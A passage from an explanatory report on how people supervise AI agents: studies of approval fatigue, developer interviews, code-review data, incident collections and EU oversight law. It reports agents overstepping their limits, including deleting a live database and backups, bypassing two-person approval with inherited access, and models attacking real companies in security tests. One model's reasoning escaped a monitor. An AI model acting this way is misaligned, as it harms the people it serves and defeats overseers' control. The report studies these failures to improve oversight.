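Each Magentic-UI study had twelve participants, so the results can show how people go wrong but not how often supervisors in general do. The larger experiments used volunteers, students or paid online participants, who had little to lose from a bad approval and did not know the work as well as an engineer knows a database.

The tasks were also short. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' test took 8 to 16 steps, and those in Hossain and colleagues' study took at most 12. Many deployed agents run for similarly few steps; *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But the experimental sessions lasted only 15 minutes to an hour, so they cannot show how carefully someone reads the fiftieth request of the week. Some agents now work for hours and produce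 traces far longer than the ones participants already found tiring.

Errors were unusually common, as in the simulator studies. Half of the answers in the final Magentic-UI study were wrong, and participants knew their job was to judge the answers.

Better agents will change some results more than others. Many failures in He and colleagues' study came from invalid commands that a current model would rarely issue, and the best number of checks falls as steps become more reliable. The misleading effect of a sensible plan may even grow, because a stronger model writes more convincing plans. Testing supervisors on strong agents is also difficult because failures are hard to collect. Canale and Soulis ran their strongest worker on 210 further attempts to find failures for the benchmark. It failed repeatedly on only three tasks, and usually completed even those when they replayed the runs.

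## Evidence from AI agents in everyday use

Researchers studying supervision at work have to rely on interviews with supervisors, software logs, and reports people make after something has gone badly wrong, because nobody there plants errors and tells supervisors to look for them. Most of this evidence comes from programming, where companies adopted agents early.

### How developers oversee their agents

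*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers about how they supervised coding agents. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

They described four kinds of oversight:

- Before a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete, and kept a file of standing instructions up to date.
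- They drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces.
- While the agent worked, they could watch it and step in.
- Afterwards, they reviewed and tested the result.

In practice, developers rarely watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the pieces were small and the agent finished each one quickly. Developers who did notice trouble during a run often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. One had found that correcting the agent partway through didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. Starting again works for draft code, but it would be dangerous in the database change, where a fresh run after step 5 could convert the prices to pence a second time.

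Developers checked the agent's work mainly by reviewing it, and they reviewed more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts.

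### Four shortcuts

To save time, the developers made assumptions that usually hold but could each fail in the database change.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent does what its plan says | The plan includes a backup test, but the agent skips it because the spare machine is down |
| Work that passes its tests is correct | The data check only counts records, so scrambled names pass |
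| A quick look will reveal any problem | The agent never restored the alerts, and nothing on the screen draws attention to this |
| The agent can be trusted on unfamiliar material | An engineer new to this kind of database can't tell a safe command from a destructive one |

Several developers trusted the plan to show what the agent would do. One looked only at the plan and the result, and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." This trust may be misplaced, because agents in the experiments on plan approval often failed even with a good plan.

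The last assumption is the hardest to correct, because the person making it lacks the knowledge to see when it is wrong. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, but it is weaker evidence than it seems if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

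Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. Their interviews can't show how many errors go unnoticed because of these shortcuts. The developers were also keen early users at well-funded firms and gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who supervise longer runs may behave differently.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

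*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used logs to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

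Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. But automatic approval and interruptions both roughly doubled, and an agent that never pauses for approval gives its user more to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore have risen even if experienced users watched each run no more closely than beginners. Experienced users may also have been doing harder work. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

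Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than catching an error. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful when an agent detects its own uncertainty, but they would not have helped with the agents that kept using an old version of a calendar tool, because those agents were confident.

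In a separate sample of single actions from other companies' software, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, a supervisor who approved only irreversible actions would see about eight requests per thousand actions, few enough to read properly. However, an AI model classified the actions, and it tended to overestimate human involvement. It also classified each action separately, so it could miss harm that builds up over several steps.

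### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code users have plenty of opportunity to develop it, since they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

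A high approval rate does not by itself show neglect. Most commands are harmless, and a perfectly careful supervisor would also approve 97% of them if only 3% deserved refusal. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Fatigue lowered the refusal rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

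Anthropic's automated check, a program that uses AI models to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands the program allowed, which would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. They did worse on these commands than on the ones the program blocked, which suggests that the same commands were hard for both to catch.

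The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so engineers looking after their own database would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. In an earlier and much smaller test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

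Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands. It doesn't mean that 39% of the plans were wrong, because rejecting a plan may just be part of drafting it, as in the interviews.

The figures support reducing routine approvals more strongly than they support replacing them with watching the agent. Approving every command apparently catches little, and many people had already stopped doing it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. But the interviewed developers rarely watched their agents, and the logs don't show how often an interruption came in time to prevent harm. The hold point before step 5 of the database change is therefore still safer than relying on an engineer to interrupt the agent in time.

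### Twice as many changes, fewer readers

A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 of its developers for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) and found that average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

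Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, doubling each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, meaning that they removed the change and went back to the earlier code, did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the reduced human review did no harm, for several reasons:

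- Developers revert only what they notice. If fewer people read the code, they may also find fewer faults to revert.
- A team may repair a fault with a further change instead of reverting the original. Pull requests labelled as bug fixes grew 2.6-fold per developer, faster than the total. He and colleagues could not tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. They did find that authors of AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a fix than with a new feature.
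- That comparison covered at most 14 days after each change. SOHO's faulty command sequence did no harm for almost 16 months, and Knight's for seven years.
- A stable share still allows more reverts in total. The number per developer grew about 1.4-fold.

He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. It also doesn't measure what reviewers no longer learn. An engineer who approves a change without reading it will know less about the system when it fails.

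Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after accounting for each contributor's weight, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among people the audit calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of them already worked with little review.

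AI review has not clearly reduced the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, and those whose teams used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews. The study also describes one company that tells its agents that people must not review the code at all.

### What 695 reported failures have in common

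Unlike usage logs, which cover ordinary sessions, incident collections contain only runs that went wrong. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined two public collections with 3,754 records. They searched these for agent products, tags and titles, removed duplicates, and checked 950 candidates against the original news reports. They kept 695 in which a real system had failed in its dealings with people.

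Two researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could fall into more than one. They also coded each incident as low autonomy, where a person took part in every contribution the system made, or high autonomy, where the system acted alone between points of human involvement. They coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well. The table shows the six kinds of failure that matter most for supervision, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

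| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
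| An attempt to stop the agent or take over failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could undo or properly repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

The lack of any real chance to stop the agent stands out at high autonomy. Either the agent acted too fast for anyone to react, or it took a serious step without pausing for approval. Wang and colleagues do not count the two separately, so it is unclear from their data how many of the 54 incidents a hold point might have prevented. In one incident, an attacker's routine-sounding request led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records without an approval step.

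As with accident reports, these shares don't show how often agents fail. Journalists are more likely to report a deleted database than a wrong number that is easy to miss, which may be why unnoticed errors look rarer at high autonomy. The low-autonomy group also contains many chatbots that follow no procedure, and the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent. The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents are missing.

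### A database deleted in nine seconds

One of the 54 incidents resembles the database change gone wrong. In 2026 a company called PocketOS was using a coding agent, Cursor, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Wang and colleagues, who drew on press reports, the agent used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to destroy live data, though this was not apparent. In about nine seconds the agent deleted the live database and all the backups stored at the same level.

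A person watching the screen could hardly have interrupted in time, and reading the plan would not have helped if it mentioned only the test copy. It would have helped if the company had taken two ordinary precautions, giving the agent a token that worked only on the test copy and keeping a backup that the token could not affect. For the database change, the agent should likewise not be able to delete the backup it makes in step 3. Otherwise a single wrong command could destroy both the tables and their backup.

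The agent later said, "I violated every principle I was given." This statement is a poor basis for an investigation because an agent's explanation of its own actions may not reflect what caused them.

A required approval can fail if the agent inherits someone's authority. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent received an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug. Live changes normally needed approval from two people, but this access let the agent bypass that rule. The agent deleted and recreated the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

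### Models told that they had no internet access

Supervisors can also cause a failure by including false information in their instructions. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Each model had to find hidden text on a fictional company's computer. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test computers were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic called in July a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

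Anthropic's first report treated the incidents mainly as operational failures and said the models had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this account in September. The models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic now thinks they interpreted that evidence in ways that justified continuing.

How much better instructions would have helped depended on the model:

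- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was a permitted one, because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

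A false instruction therefore started all four incidents but does not fully explain them. Correcting the text would have removed what misled Opus 4.7, but stopping Mythos 5 required a barrier that did not depend on its judgement. "No internet access" is a precondition that a short program could have tested before each run by trying to open a web page, without anyone having to trust the partner or the model. Similarly, when a database agent is told that it is working on a copy, the team should have a program confirm this before the run, because the agent may take risks with a copy that it should not take with the live shop.

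Later review was slow to find the incidents. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 recorded transcripts, but the search missed the fourth, from January, which was found only in August. Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A person who checks someone's work by relying on that person's account has the same weakness. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

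### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Good oversight requires knowledge of the task, sustained attention and an understanding of what the agent has done so far.
2. People keep these abilities by using them, for instance by gathering evidence and weighing alternatives.
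3. An agent takes over most of that work and leaves the person with approvals.
4. The longer someone supervises agents, the worse they therefore become at it, or in the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer".
5. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person will accept.

Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings from people who wrote essays with AI, developers' complaints that they can no longer stay attentive, and studies that link generative AI use to weaker critical thinking. They also cite the interviews with 17 developers, but these are not independent support because Passi co-wrote both papers.

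None of this directly shows that people get worse at supervising agents over time. Writing an essay with a chatbot is a different task, and the interviews took place at a single point in time. The testers' refusal rate fell from 17% to 5% within a session, which probably reflects tiredness or habit that a break might reverse, rather than lost skill that would take practice to regain. The developer who released code in an unfamiliar language had no skill in that language to lose, though he may have missed a chance to learn it.

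The second step has better support, because research on procedural skills shows that accuracy fades without practice. But that research describes people who stop using a skill altogether. An engineer who only presses "approve" practises neither writing code nor judging it, while a developer who reads an agent's code every day still practises reading code, and may lose the ability to write it sooner than the ability to judge it.

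Some evidence also suggests that people do not simply withdraw from supervising. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted more, although that may have other causes. Within Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is a sensible response to a better agent, but these figures don't show whether the staff could still have done the work themselves.

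Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can mislead and don't prevent fatigue. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that current rules still depend on human overseers.

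The replies are reasonable, but they mostly defend the need for oversight. A firm could test whether the skill erodes by planting errors in agents' work before engineers start supervising and again a year later, and by comparing engineers who sometimes do the work unaided with those who never do. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors and regular unaided work, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and having people record their own view before they see the agent's. They warn that measuring overseers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff.

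### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or the safety of critical infrastructure. An agent that alters an online shop's database would normally fall outside these rules.

Article 14 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. Halting in a safe state requires more than a stop button. If someone halted the database change between steps 2 and 7, the shop would stay closed, perhaps with half-altered tables, so a safe stop would need its own procedure.

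Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Junior pilots seldom corrected their captains, which shows that authority matters as much as knowledge. The article does not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, so an employer could appoint a trained and senior person who still approves nearly everything. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duties to conflict with the shortcuts that developers take to save time.

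As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Employers should therefore check the dates in the current version of the Act.
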